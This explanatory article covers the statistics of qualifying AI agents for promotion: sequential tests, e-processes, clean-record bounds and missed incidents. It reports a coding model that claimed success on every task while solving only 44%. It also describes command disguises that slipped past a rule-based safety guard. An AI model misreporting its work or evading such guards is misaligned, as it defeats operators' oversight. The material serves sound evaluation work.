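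| Wrongful refusal at 0.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Average updates at 0.5% | 516 | 343 |
| Average updates at 1% | 464 | 498 |
| Average updates at 2% | 296 | 249 |
| Most updates possible | 523 | No limit |

Most of the saving comes from good agents with clear records. An agent at the target has a 37% chance of passing at update 198 and a 60% chance of having passed by update 290. Under the single-look test, it must continue to about update 520 even though the result is hardly in doubt. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low can be shorter on average at either of the two rates being tested.

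That proof doesn't cover the rates in between. An agent with a 1% rate gains and loses evidence at nearly the same pace, so it can stay between the limits for a long time. About 35% of such agents are still without a decision after 523 updates, and 10% after 1,000. Even at the target rate, 14% of agents need more than 523 updates. The operator should therefore set a maximum number of updates. Refusing every agent without a decision after update 936 raises the chance of wrongful refusal from 3.0% to 4.3% and cannot raise the chance of false promotion.

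A single look is better when the operator has a firm deadline or expects agents with rates between the two limits. It is nearly as good as continuous checking when incidents take a long time to discover, because engineers may have supervised all 523 updates before the operator can judge the first one.

### Why the operator can stop at any time

The guarantee against false promotion has a short proof. If an agent's true rate is 2%, the average factor by which one update multiplies the evidence is

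0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × (0.005/0.02) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

The evidence therefore does not tend to grow, and at higher rates it tends to shrink. At a 3% rate, for example, the average factor is 0.992.

Suppose we freeze the evidence the first time it reaches 20. Each update before then multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1, and later updates don't change it. After any number of updates, its average over all possible records is therefore still at most 1. Let P be the chance that the evidence has reached 20 by then. Records in which it has reached 20 contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%.

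This holds for any number of updates. The operator can promote the agent only if the evidence reaches 20 at some point, so no choice of when to look or stop can raise the chance of false promotion above 5%. The proof doesn't use the refusal limit, so the limit is non-binding, like the harm rule for scheduled looks.

Statisticians call a running measure like this an e-process. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis under test is true, its average value is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops. Ville's inequality, the general form of the proof, states that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A test with this property is called anytime-valid.

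The operator is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the agent is unacceptable. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the operator is unlikely ever to turn one dollar into 20, no matter how they decide when to stop.

The operator can choose other bets without losing the guarantee. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, explain that the ratio of the two probabilities is the e-process whose logarithm grows fastest on average if the alternative it bets on is true. If the operator expects an incident rate of 0.1% and bets on that instead of 0.5%, a faultless agent passes after 157 updates instead of 198. But each incident then cancels 156 clean updates instead of 91, which puts a good agent that has occasional incidents at a disadvantage.

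### What the guarantee assumes about the incident rate

The proof requires an unacceptable agent to have at least a 2% chance of an incident on every update, whatever has happened so far. An agent whose chance averages at least 2% but sometimes falls below that may pass the test.

For example, an agent might have an incident rate of 0.1% during a quiet period and 5% afterwards. If the quiet period lasts for the first 198 updates, the agent has an 82% chance of passing the sequential test before the harder work begins. It would almost never pass the single-look test, because the remaining 325 updates would cause about 16 incidents. A minimum period of a month, as in the single-look test, reduces this danger if the operator checks that the evidence is still at least 20 when the month ends.

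Repeated work weakens the evidence under continuous checking just as it does in a single-look test. If the agent updates each library in ten services, 198 clean updates may amount to only 20 independent trials, and an agent with the unacceptable incident rate of 2% would complete 20 trials without an incident 67% of the time.

The order of the trials matters too. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes tests of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The testers generated a realistic mix of emergencies but ran them in batches because it was easier, grouping all the broken pipes together, for example. Littlewood and Wright point out that the testers then had to finish every batch before judging the result. A sequential test of the library agent would likewise give the operator a misleading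 result if the easy updates came first.

### From a verdict to a running bound

The operator may also want to know how high the incident rate could be. The same method can test any other rate. To test 3% instead of 2%, the operator replaces the 0.98 and 0.02 in the formula with 0.97 and 0.03. The rates not yet ruled out form a confidence sequence, a range that the operator can update after every trial. At 95% confidence, the chance that this range ever excludes the true rate during the test is at most 5%.

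An ordinary upper confidence bound makes that promise only for one planned look, so it can be lower:

| Record | Upper bound, one planned look | Upper bound, valid at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 incidents in 198 updates | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 0 incidents in 523 updates | 0.57% | 1.07% |
| 5 incidents in 523 updates | 2.0% | 2.7% |

An operator who has been watching the record all along, and might have stopped earlier, should use the right-hand column.

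*CELEUS* (2026) gives an example of the guarantee failing in evaluations where people or programs grade a language model's answers until the confidence interval for its error rate is narrow enough. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same graded answers to divide the questions into groups and to calculate the interval. In a simulation, its final interval missed the true error rate 16.1% of the time, although the guaranteed maximum was 5%. Methods that built the interval from e-processes missed it between 2.1% and 3.0% of the time.

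*CELEUS* also reduces the amount of grading. It uses a smaller model to predict which answers are wrong, and prioritizes the questions whose grades should be most informative. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it needed 3,242 graded answers, compared with 8,144 for a plainer e-process method. Across three sets of questions, the reduction was between 54% and 62%. Both methods allowed continuous checking, so the reduction came from how *CELEUS* selects questions and predicts wrong answers, not from stopping early.

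The intervals in these experiments were five percentage points wide, which is adequate for comparing language models but far too wide to tell a library agent at 0.5% from one at 2%.

### Searching for a weakness

Auditors often choose each test case based on the last result, to find a system's weak spots quickly. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to make such searches statistically sound. Their null hypothesis is that the system meets a required standard on every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of its work. At each step, the auditor can pick any such group and bet that the system falls below the standard there.

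In one experiment, an automated auditor tested a program that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The required standard was 83%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In another experiment, on science questions, an auditor given the weak spot in advance could prove the failure with 15 to 25 cases.

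Proving that a system has passed takes longer. Zhou and colleagues show that until the auditor has used up a budget of cases fixed in advance, no anytime-valid test can be more likely to pass a sound system than to pass an unsound one by mistake, because the auditor might still find a weakness. A pass also means little if the auditor searches badly. In the study's simulations, auditors who chose cases by a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness.

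The library agent can pass early because its test covers only the average incident rate on work as it arrives. An agent could therefore pass at update 198 and still be poor at urgent security fixes. An operator who suspects such a weakness could run a separate search for it, with its own budget.

E-processes can also monitor an agent during a single task. In Sadhuka and colleagues' method, another program scores each step, and the test stops the agent once the scores look enough like those of past failures. On one set of tasks, this kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The true probabilities of the scores are unknown, so the method estimates them from earlier runs with known outcomes.

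### The power that a simple rule gives up

A rule that hardly ever promotes anything keeps false promotions rare, but it also misses real improvements. Yu, whose simulated robot programs showed the danger of repeated checking, measured this drawback. In the simulation, the existing control program succeeded in 56.5% of attempts and a better one in 64.5%.

| Rule for promoting the new program | Promotes one that is no better | Promotes one that is 8 points better | Attempts |
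|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 1.5 times the margin of error | 0.2% | Not reported | 100 |
| Gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| E-process | 0.3% | 61% | 920 on average |
| Sequential ratio test that allows for a range of gains | 0.7% | 86% | 700 on average |

With 100 attempts for each program, the first rule requires a gain of about 20 points. An ordinary binomial calculation suggests that a program eight points better would pass only about 4% of the time. Yu's system uses this rule because it needs no running total, which suits a language model with limited memory. The sequential tests used seven to nine times as many attempts, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it does show what an operator could gain by continuing to test when the first hundred attempts are inconclusive.

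Yu also compared ways of choosing among eight saved versions of a real program. Taking the latest version gave a 60% success rate on held-out tasks. Choosing with the e-process gave 53.9%, and requiring a 12-point gain gave 50.0%. This program had improved steadily during training, which Yu notes is the easiest case for taking the latest version. Still, a guarantee against false promotion doesn't ensure that the operator gets the best system.

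The guarantee also depended on giving both programs the same starting positions. Yu simulated batches of related attempts, like repeated updates of one library, in which conditions helped or hurt only one program for the whole batch. The false promotion rates of the sequential rules rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%.

### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Statisticians disagree about whether an analyst should have to adjust for repeated checking. For example, two operators might each have an agent that has caused one incident in 236 updates. One operator planned to look only once, at update 236, while the other checked after every update and was ready to promote the agent as soon as its record looked good enough.

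A frequentist judges a rule by how often it would be wrong over many uses, and so would say the two operators have different evidence. The first operator's rule promotes a 2% agent 4.9% of the time, while the second's, if it allows each of the six records from the earlier tests, does so about 13% of the time within 523 updates.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible incident rates, and revises it using the record. The result, called the posterior, depends on the numbers of updates and incidents but not on the operator's plans. If both operators start by treating every rate as equally likely, both should now be 95.1% sure that their agent's rate is below 2%. On this view, it would be strange to trust an agent less, given the same record, because its operator had looked at the results more often.

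Both sides are right, but about different questions. If the incident rates of the agents that operators test are spread as the prior describes, at least 95% of the agents promoted at 95% certainty will have rates below 2%, whenever the operators choose to stop. But the prior in this example treats a 90% rate as no less likely than a 1% rate, and it assumes that hardly any agents have rates close to 2%. If many real candidates have rates just above 2%, the 95% figure no longer holds, and repeated checking lets more of them through. The frequentist guarantee covers every unacceptable agent, including those with rates just above 2%.

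Wald's test limits the chance of promoting a bad agent, and its evidence can also be used to calculate the probability that an agent meets the target. If half of all candidates are at the 0.5% target and half are at 2%, evidence of 20 makes the odds 20 to 1 that the agent meets the target, a probability of 95.2%. If only one candidate in ten is at the target, the same evidence gives a probability of 69%. The chance of promoting a 2% agent is below 5% in both cases.

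For a qualification test, the frequentist limit is safer to put in the protocol, because an operator who wants the agent to pass can choose a generous prior as easily as a convenient moment to stop. The posterior is still worth reporting, because the person signing the promotion is likely to ask how probable it is, given the test results, that the agent meets the threshold.

### How much clean operation a failure should require

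Littlewood and Wright faced this problem with the reactor software. The reactor's owner had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. This required about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would have to find and remove the fault, and the software would need another test.

One proposal was to repeat the original test after a failure, giving the software no credit for its earlier successes. This ignores the failure too. Littlewood and Wright argue that a failure near the start is a bad sign about the software and the people who built it, so the next test should be longer. A system that can repeat the same test indefinitely will also eventually pass, as with the restart rule for agents.

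They calculated instead how many emergencies in total the software would have to face, given the number of failures so far. They used a Bayesian method that began by treating every failure rate as equally likely:

| Failures so far | Total needed for 99% certainty that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total needed for 99% certainty of no failure in the next 46 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
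| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the requirement in the middle column, software that fails in the first emergency must handle another 6,634 without a failure. If it fails in the 1,000th, it must handle 5,635 more, and if it fails in the 4,602nd, only 2,033 more. A late failure therefore leads to an easier test than the original.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the requirement in the right-hand column, which always makes the next test longer. Even after a failure in the 4,602nd emergency, the software must handle another 4,627. They also think this requirement is better because it is based on a prediction about the next 46 emergencies, which takes the whole range of possible failure rates into account. Being 99% sure that the rate is below some limit leaves a 1% chance that it is above the limit by an unknown amount.

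An ordinary frequentist calculation gives totals exactly one higher than the Bayesian totals in the middle column, but the two methods agree this closely only if the operator checks the results once. If the operator instead extends the test to the next total in the middle column after each failure, software that fails in exactly one emergency in 1,000 has about a 2.4% chance of passing with three failures or fewer, not 1%. This calculation assumes, as Littlewood and Wright do, that repairs leave the failure rate unchanged.

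The library agent's operator could adopt any of these rules. This table gives the number of further clean updates that each would require after a first incident:

| First incident at update | Repeat a 148-update test | 95% sure that the rate is below 2% | Predicted chance that the next update is bad is at most 1 in 150 | Evidence of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 225 | 288 | 280 |
| 100 | 148 | 135 | 198 | 190 |
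| 148 | 148 | 87 | 150 | 142 |

An agent with no incidents passes the three middle rules after 148 updates and Wald's test after 198. After an incident, Wald's test requires almost as much further clean operation as the prediction rule. It is the only one of the four that holds the chance of promoting a 2% agent at or below 5% when the operator can keep testing indefinitely.

Assuming that repairs change nothing is usually cautious, because removing a fault usually helps. But a repair can also introduce a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules don't allow for this, which they thought would be hard to model. Their totals are therefore a reasonable minimum after a careful repair, but too low if the repair might have made the software less safe.

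## What a record with no incidents proves

An operator whose agent has never caused an incident still has to decide how much the clean record proves. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed this question for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Any estimate of risk from such a record assumes that the trials are independent and that the record includes every incident, and a clean record can't confirm either assumption.

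### The exact bound and the rule of three

For a clean record, the sum behind the upper confidence bound shrinks to a single term, (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the bound at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten clean trials, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, which gives the 25.9% that Taneja and Weber cite against the rule of "ten clean approvals".

After n trials with no incidents, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the probability of an incident as 3/n. This is the Poisson limit of 3.00/T, where T is the total exposure and each trial counts as one unit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have operated on more than 30 patients.

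| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it conservative. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995, so a tenfold lower rate takes about ten times as many. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and excluding 1% takes 459 trials.

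### Why the bound is not a forecast

A forecast for the eleventh trial has to average over all the rates the agent might have, so the operator needs a prior. Neither the 25.9% bound nor the observed rate of zero is a sensible forecast.

Suppose the operator starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After ten clean trials, each rate p has a weight of (1 − p)^10, so high rates count for much less than low ones. Adding up p × (1 − p)^10 over all rates gives 1/132, and adding up the weights alone gives 1/11, so the average rate is (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12. The next trial therefore has an 8.3% chance of failing. After n clean trials, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

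This forecast depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for assuming little, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With it, the forecast chance of failure on the next trial after ten clean ones is 1 in 22 instead of 1 in 12. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such disagreements as a reason to base the prior on real information. It also warns that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire when the number goes into a later calculation.

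For example, suppose an operator is choosing between an old process that goes wrong 15% of the time and an agent with ten clean trials. The old process looks better if the operator uses the upper bound of 25.9% as the agent's failure rate, but the agent looks better if the operator uses the 8.3% forecast. The upper bound belongs in a pass rule because it limits the chance of a false promotion, but an operator who wants to estimate costs should use the forecast.

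### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

The probability ratio in Wald's test also measures how strongly a clean record supports the target rate over the unacceptable one. For the library agent, 149 clean updates are 9.6 times as probable at the target rate as at the unacceptable rate, so someone who started with even odds on the two rates should end with odds of 9.6 to 1 in favor of the target.

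Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that test whether a language model will produce harmful answers. She divides the probability at the higher harm rate by the probability at the lower one, so a ratio below 1 favours the safer model. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. For a benchmark of that size, the ratios are:

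| Harmful answers in 520 | Comparing 0.1% with 0.05% | Comparing 1% with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% / 77.1% = 0.77 | 0.54% / 7.4% = 0.073 |
| One | 30.9% / 20.1% = 1.54 | 2.8% / 19.3% = 0.15 |

At the lower pair of rates, a clean result is weak evidence, because even the worse model would usually produce no harmful answers in the test. For someone who starts at 50%, it would reduce the probability that the model has the higher rate to 44%. At the higher pair, the same result would reduce that probability to about 7%.

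Kaur concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. When 520 prompts are used to compare a given failure rate with half that rate, this is true if the higher rate is above about 0.13%. But it doesn't mean that a clean result would outweigh a failure pointing the other way, because both results can favour the safer model. Kaur acknowledges that this happens when the higher rate is 1%. A model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one is fewer than expected. If the higher rate is below about 0.27%, one harmful answer does count against the model.

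This reasoning also treats harmful answers as interchangeable. If the question is whether a model can give working instructions for a weapon at all, one confirmed example answers it, but a test that finds none does little to rule out that the model would give them on rare occasions.

A benchmark result with no failures is evidence only about prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. She had no comparable collection of real attacks, so the benchmarks may still represent those well.

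### Is there a rate below which benchmarks can't help?

Kaur claims that below a certain harm rate, no benchmark of feasible size can provide a given amount of evidence that a model is safe. Suppose testers want to distinguish a harm rate of p from a rate of p/2. Each prompt that produces no harm multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by about 1 − p/2, so n such prompts multiply them by about e^(−np/2). Halving the odds requires np/2 to be at least 0.693. If the testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a clean record can't halve the odds when p is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000.

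The arithmetic is right, and choosing a different comparison doesn't help much. If the alternative is a model that never does harm, the limit moves only to about 1 in 144,000. Halving the odds is also a modest goal. Kaur bases the required reduction on how bad each of the two errors would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the clean record has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 clean prompts, but distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

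But the limit depends on how many prompts testers can run. With ten million, they could halve the odds for harms as rare as 1 in 7.2 million. A clean run of 100,000 prompts still excludes any harm rate above 0.003%, which is enough for many purposes. The library agent's operator only needs to exclude a rate of 2%, which is well within the limit. The limit matters for harms so severe that even 1 in 100,000 would be too many.

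Kaur's limit also assumes that testers use a fixed set of prompts and wait for a rare harm to appear. A skilled attacker may provoke the harm far more often. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack would then be nine times as probable with the acceptable model. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real attack.

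The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the difference between the two success rates. If the attack also succeeded against acceptable models 85% of the time, five failures in a row would provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective attack. Testers therefore need to know how an attack performs against a model with the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models for comparison but almost never report the result. She also warns against inflating the count, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has carried out only one attack.

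Kaur has identified a real limit, but it applies only to tests that wait for rare failures. Planting malicious packages in the library agent's test avoids that limit in the same way as a selective attack does.

### The same zeros can cover 169 attempts or 10

A clean record can also support very different claims depending on what the agent will do after the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. The test was meant to show whether a language model could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. Complete successes would be rare, so the testers prepared a starting point for each milestone and ran the model from there ten times. On one task, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone.

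Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt and used 97.5% confidence.

The least favourable case for the task as a whole is that the model has the same chance p of passing each milestone. Forty failures in a row rule out any p for which (1 − p)^40 is below 2.5%, so p could still be as high as 8.8%. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

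If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a run can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. That chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes it needs don't have to be consecutive. The binomial sum puts its chance of completing the task at up to 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts. After 20 attempts, the chance could be about 9%, compared with 0.1% if failures erased all progress.

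An operator therefore needs to know what the agent can save between attempts. An agent that can write notes to a file or leave a half-finished installation in place may be closer to the second case, even if each conversation starts from scratch.

Both figures also depend on the assumption that the model is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption. Suppose the model finds a password that gets it past all four milestones in 8.8% of real deployments and always fails otherwise. Separate tests of each milestone would show an 8.8% success rate, but the chance of completing the task would also be 8.8%, not 1 in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often a model completes the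 whole task.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear reactors met the limits of clean records decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing this reliability at 95% confidence would take three times as much operation without a failure, or about 30 billion hours, by the rule of three.

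Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and a fault is either there or not. Butler and Finelli explain that the randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order. The program fails when it receives one that triggers a fault.

Running several programs and taking a majority vote does not get around the limit, because the programs may fail together, and testing whether they do so often enough to matter would take as long as testing the whole system. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second and fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 93 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. An operator who has three language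 models check each other's work has the same problem, because all three may miss the same kind of error.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no other knowledge should expect after a clean test of length T. If the person starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely, the clean test gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λT). The chance of surviving a further time t at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the weights gives

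chance of no failure in the next t = T/(T + t)

When the period ahead is as long as the failure-free record, the chance of getting through it without a failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000 without one. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers would need to have seen a billion already. An agent that has run for 30 days without a failure would have a 75% chance of another ten and a 50% chance of another 30.

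Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

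Later authors often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its developers can feasibly gather. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important that the program judging the results was right. An AI developer who extends a benchmark to ten million prompts would have the same problem, because if the grader misses one harmful answer in ten, more prompts won't reveal the missed answers.

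### Adding what the operator already believes

Besides clean trials, an operator may have other evidence, such as engineers' checks of the design or years of good performance by earlier versions. A Bayesian can include this evidence in the prior, but few people could honestly give a probability for every possible incident rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that when there are few or no failures, the details of the prior can determine the result.

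Conservative Bayesian inference requires the operator to state only a confidence θ that the agent's incident rate is at or below some very low level ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim the operator wants to make, for example that the rate is at most p.

When the record is clean, finding this prior takes two steps:

1. The operator is θ confident that the rate is between zero and ε. A clean record is least probable at the top of that range, so the method puts all of this probability at exactly ε.
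2. The remaining 1 − θ could be at any rate above ε. The most damaging place for it is just above p. There the claim is false, but a clean record is still as probable as it can be for an agent that breaks the limit.

The prior now contains only two rates. After n clean trials, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If an agent's incident rate per trial, ε, is so close to zero that the agent is practically faultless, its chance of completing n trials without an incident, (1 − ε)^n, is about 1. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that the agent is this reliable, gives the other 10% to a rate just above 1%, and then sees 100 trials with no incidents. An agent with the higher rate would produce such a record 36.6% of the time. The operator's confidence that the rate is at most 1% is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.366), or 96%.

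The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1% depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior confidence | If the belief is that the agent is faultless | If the belief is that its rate is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 512 | 569 |
| 50% | 293 | 326 |
| 90% | 75 | 83 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary calculation, without a prior, requires 299 trials. An operator who is 50% confident that the agent is faultless therefore needs almost as many, and one who is only 10% confident needs far more. An operator who is 95% confident already has the required confidence and doesn't need the test.

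In the example with 100 clean trials, the test raised the operator's confidence from 90% to 96%, so most of the final confidence came from the prior. If the operator should have been only 50% confident at the start, the same trials would raise that to 73%.

The method also can't support a claim stronger than the original belief. Zhao and colleagues note that an operator who starts with a belief about rates up to 0.1% can never use clean trials to support a lower limit. The prior doesn't distinguish an agent at 0.1% from a better one, so the method always uses the worst case that the prior allows.

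Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Suppose the operator is again 90% confident that the agent is faultless, has seen 100 clean trials, and wants to know the chance that the next 100 will also be clean. The seemingly cautious assumption that a faulty agent would fail half the time would push the forecast close to 100%, because 100 clean trials would then practically prove that the agent isn't faulty.

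The worst case is a faulty agent with an incident rate of about 0.7%, low enough to pass the test fairly often and high enough to cause incidents afterwards. Under this worst case, the chance of another 100 clean trials is 97.4%. Someone who started by treating every incident rate as equally likely would put that chance at 50%.

### What could justify such a prior for an AI system

Zhao and colleagues suggest first asking how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered how much such a history can prove. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

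Three earlier successes therefore justify 80% confidence, and eight justify 90%. To reach 90% for the library agent, its developers would need eight earlier agents, each used long enough to show that it was practically faultless. Few developers could have such a history, and any who did would already have collected far more clean trials than the prior would save them.

The earlier agents must also resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in training data, size and behaviour, so good results with the old model are weak grounds for 90% confidence in the new one.

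Engineers sometimes gain confidence in a program by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers can't yet do this for the machine-learning systems that drive autonomous vehicles. Even for ordinary software, the proof may contain a mistake or the specification may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

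They also distinguished the belief that a program has no faults from the belief that it has a low failure rate, which safety standards tend to mix up. Good engineering is evidence that a program may have no faults, but not that it has a particular failure rate. A small program with a single purpose could realistically have no faults, but a language model that handles open-ended tasks could not, so an operator would have to justify believing that the model's failure rate is low but not zero. Past engineering practice provides little evidence about that rate.

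A more promising approach is to put the prior on something simpler than the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could have a separate safety system, without machine learning, that does little more than stop it safely. For the library agent, the safety system might be a short program that blocks any package missing from an approved list. Engineers can inspect it, test it exhaustively and perhaps prove that it works. They might then have good reason to be 90% confident that no unapproved package gets through, but they would not have the same reason to be confident that the agent will choose the right version of an approved one.

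Even a simple guard may deserve less confidence than its designers expect. Taneja and Weber's guard uses fixed rules, not a language model, to recognise dangerous commands. They tested it on 59 commands rewritten without changing their effect, and it recognised about 75% of them. It recognised every command wrapped inside another, but only one of five disguised with extra quotation marks, and none of the three that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another. Taneja and Weber say they did not design the guard to withstand an agent that deliberately evades it. An operator who had assumed that such a guard was practically faultless would have started with the wrong prior, and 100 clean trials with ordinary commands would have reinforced the mistake.

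## Why incidents may be missing from the record

If the library agent's log shows no incidents in 299 updates, the agent may have caused none, it may have caused some that nobody noticed, or the engineers may have stopped its bad updates. The operator wants to know how many incidents the agent would cause without the engineers, and can't learn that directly from a clean log.

### How missed incidents change the bound

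Let p be the true incident rate per trial and d the fraction of incidents that someone notices. If every incident is equally easy to notice, incidents enter the log at a rate of d × p per trial. A log with no incidents therefore sets an upper limit on d × p, and the operator has to divide that limit by d to get an upper limit on p.

At 95% confidence, 299 trials with no recorded incidents rule out a recorded incident rate of 1% or more. If the operator notices only half of all incidents, the same result rules out only a true rate of 2% or more. Ruling out a true rate of 1% would then take 598 trials with no recorded incidents.

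Detection can be far worse than that if the operator relies on the agent's own account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes trials of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check showed it had solved the task in only 44% of its trials. An operator who counted every submission as a success would have recorded no failures. In that case d is zero, and no number of clean trials puts an upper limit on the true failure rate.

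### Estimating how many incidents go unnoticed

An operator can estimate d by planting known faults and counting how many the usual checks find. The library agent's operator could make a copy of the product and slip in updates that are sure to break something. If the checks find 16 of 20, the estimate of d is 80%, but the true figure could be much lower.

The recorded incident rate and d are both uncertain. Allowing each estimate a 2.5% chance of error keeps the chance that either is wrong at or below 5%. At 97.5% confidence, 299 clean trials imply a recorded rate of at most 1.23%, and finding 16 of 20 planted faults implies a d of at least 56.3%. The true incident rate could therefore be as high as 1.23% / 56.3%, or about 2.2%.

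| Planted faults found | Estimate of d | Lowest d not ruled out | Highest incident rate not ruled out after 299 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56.3% | 2.2% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 70.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27.2% | 4.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 39.8% | 3.1% |

These figures hold only if the planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones. Engineers will probably plant the kinds of fault they already know to look for, which would make the estimate of d too high.

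Auditing a random sample of real work avoids this problem but finds few incidents. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects would give a steadier estimate, but someone would first have to find those defects.

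When the record shows no incidents, using the audit itself as the test is simpler. If auditors thoroughly re-examine 149 randomly chosen updates and find nothing wrong, that rules out a 2% incident rate, however poor the everyday checks were. This still assumes that the auditors miss nothing.

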